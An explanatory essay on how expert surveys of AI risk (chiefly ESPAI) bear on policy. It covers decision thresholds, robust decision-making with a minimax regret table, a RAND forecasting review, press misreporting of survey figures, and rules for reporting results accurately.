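*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), an account of a workshop, reports that formal methods of eliciting expert judgement are costly and that few people know both AI development and a particular area of risk. Some participants wanted to find out whether AI systems could stand in for the experts, while others worried that nobody had shown this to work. Benchmarks that compare human and AI forecasters have not yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk. It makes sense to use formal elicitation instead of a quick survey only when a small change in the experts' estimates could change the decision.

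Money for another estimate of $p$ may be better spent on estimating the threshold for acting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that it is still difficult to say how likely a model would have to be to undermine human control before mandatory safety measures were justified. A better estimate of what a safety measure costs, or how much risk it removes, could settle a decision that no survey of researchers can.

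### Choices that hold up in many futures

Expected-value reasoning requires a probability for every possible future. People who don't trust any such probabilities can use robust decision making instead. They list the plausible futures and look for an option that does tolerably well in all of them, even if it isn't the best in any. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) traces this method to work by Lempert and colleagues in 2003.

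One way to choose is by regret, the difference between what an option achieves and what the best option would have achieved in the same future. The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Below, the full measures are the policy that costs 1 and removes 10% of the risk, while a modest version costs 0.2 and removes 6%. The first three rows show average benefit minus cost:

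| | Do nothing | Modest measures | Full measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is 0.5% | 0 | −0.14 | −0.9 |
| Risk is 5% | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Risk is 15% | 0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Largest regret | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Minimax regret selects the modest measures. Expected-value reasoning selects no measures at the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, the modest measures at ESPAI's median of 5%, and the full measures at its mean of 16.2%.

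Another robust rule, max-min, is to choose the option with the best worst case. All three options do worst when the risk is 15%, so this rule leads to the full measures, however unlikely that case is. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the climate and the economy, says max-min decisions are often too conservative.

Minimax regret has a similar weakness, because someone has to decide which futures to list. If the list includes a risk above about 21%, the rule favors the full measures. Some of ESPAI's respondents gave higher estimates, so a reader who chooses not to average their answers must still decide whether to take the highest ones seriously.

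*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) combines the two approaches. It averages over uncertain numbers within each climate-economy model, then uses regret to compare policies across models with different structures, because experts don't agree on how likely each structure is to be right. A reader of ESPAI could similarly average the answers to each wording and treat "the answers are about right" and "the answers are ten times too high" as separate futures.

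Narayanan and Kapoor also want a kind of robustness, with policies that suit a range of risk estimates. But a commenter on their essay points out that they check only the low end, and asks whether policies should also help if the risk is high. In the table, doing nothing is the best choice when the risk is 0.5% but has the largest regret when it is 15%. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to the essay by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities as a complement to this kind of scenario planning, partly because people can use them to check over time whose predictions are accurate.

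### Using several methods together

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods by the research organisation RAND, applies robust thinking to AI policy by separating investments that make sense on any timeline from policies that depend on the timeline. Government staff who can evaluate AI systems and track their progress are useful on any timeline. Strict near-term safety rules are based on the assumption that powerful AI is close, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs is based on the assumption that it isn't.

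The review presents the common argument that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. If powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, the harm could be severe, whereas expertise built too soon would still be useful. But taken to extremes, this argument can justify almost any spending. Premature rules can also hold back start-ups, open models and research, and nobody can count the discoveries they prevent. In the threshold, these losses belong in $C$, and leaving them out makes acting look better than it is.

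The review recommends combining methods by looking at why their forecasts differ, instead of averaging the forecasts as if they were independent. People who expect more computing power to be enough for AGI give earlier dates than people who think AGI needs new ideas. A third group may accept early dates but expect the economy to change slowly. A policy-maker can test a plan against all three views and watch for evidence of which is right.

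The review rates the general shift towards earlier dates as highly robust because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models, and it rates specific dates and economic forecasts low. This order seems sensible, but the ratings describe how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurate. The review also acknowledges that forecasters and AI labs share social networks and incentives, which makes the methods less independent than the high rating suggests.

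The review also ties different policies to different kinds of evidence. Security measures should be based on what AI can do in tests, even before anyone sells it. Help for workers can respond to observed job losses, although governments need years to build the systems that deliver it. The review suggests agreeing in advance on events that would prompt a fresh look at policy, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself. It warns against making the response automatic, because the importance of such an event is hard to judge beforehand.

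### How officials and the press use the surveys

International reports on AI safety have tended to describe expert opinion in words. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the probability of losing control of AI particularly contested, and says that policymakers must prepare for this risk while its likelihood, nature and timing remain ambiguous. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) repeats the report's summary that some experts find loss of control within several years implausible, some think it likely, and others see a modest but serious risk. This avoids false precision, but a minister can't tell from it whether half of the field or a handful of people hold each view, which a survey can estimate.

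Newspapers and websites more often give a single number. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* opens with a 5% chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity. The 5% comes from a different question; the median for the question about people's inability to control AI was 10%. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) calls 5% the "average estimate", which most readers will take to be the mean, but the means for the three extinction questions were between 14% and 19%.

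Another popular claim is that half of AI researchers put the risk of human extinction from AI at 10% or more. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* traces the claim from the technology critic Tristan Harris to an article by the physicist Max Tegmark in Time. Harris's version mentions the inability to control AI, but Tegmark's omits it. The 10% figure matches the median answer to ESPAI's 2022 question about control, which only 162 people answered. The median was again 10% when 661 people answered that question in 2023, so Harris's version accurately describes the respondents, but Tegmark's doesn't, because the median for the broader question was 5% in both years.

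Press and academic coverage of the survey's timing questions favours the HLMI date over the date for full automation of labour (FAOL). The PYMNTS headline *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* uses the HLMI date, although the survey's FAOL date was 2116. In a small sample of papers that Tom Adamczewski compiled for AI Impacts, none gave only the FAOL date. One of the papers that gave only the HLMI date was about AI and real interest rates, where a difference of 69 years could matter a great deal.

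A summary of the survey needs correct definitions as well as both dates. The RAND review gives both dates but describes full automation of labor (FAOL) as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. ESPAI told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. A reader who trusts the review's description could wrongly conclude that researchers expect companies to take 69 years to adopt machines that can already do everything.

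### Rules for reporting a result

- Give the wording of the question, including any time limit or assumption, and the number of people who answered that question, not the whole survey.
- Write "respondents", not "AI researchers", and give the year and the response rate.
- Say whether a number is a median or a mean. For extinction, give both, and say how widely the answers varied.
- Give at least two points on a timing curve, and never the HLMI date without the FAOL date.
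- If other wordings or other groups of forecasters gave very different answers, include the most different one.
- When the result supports a policy, state the probability at which the policy stops being worthwhile, and the share of respondents above it. In 2023, 57.8% gave extremely bad outcomes from HLMI at least a 5% chance, but only 38% gave them at least 10%.

A short report of the 2023 dates could read: "15% of the invited AI researchers answered the survey. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, if science continues without major disruption. For every occupation, without that assumption, the forecast was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116."
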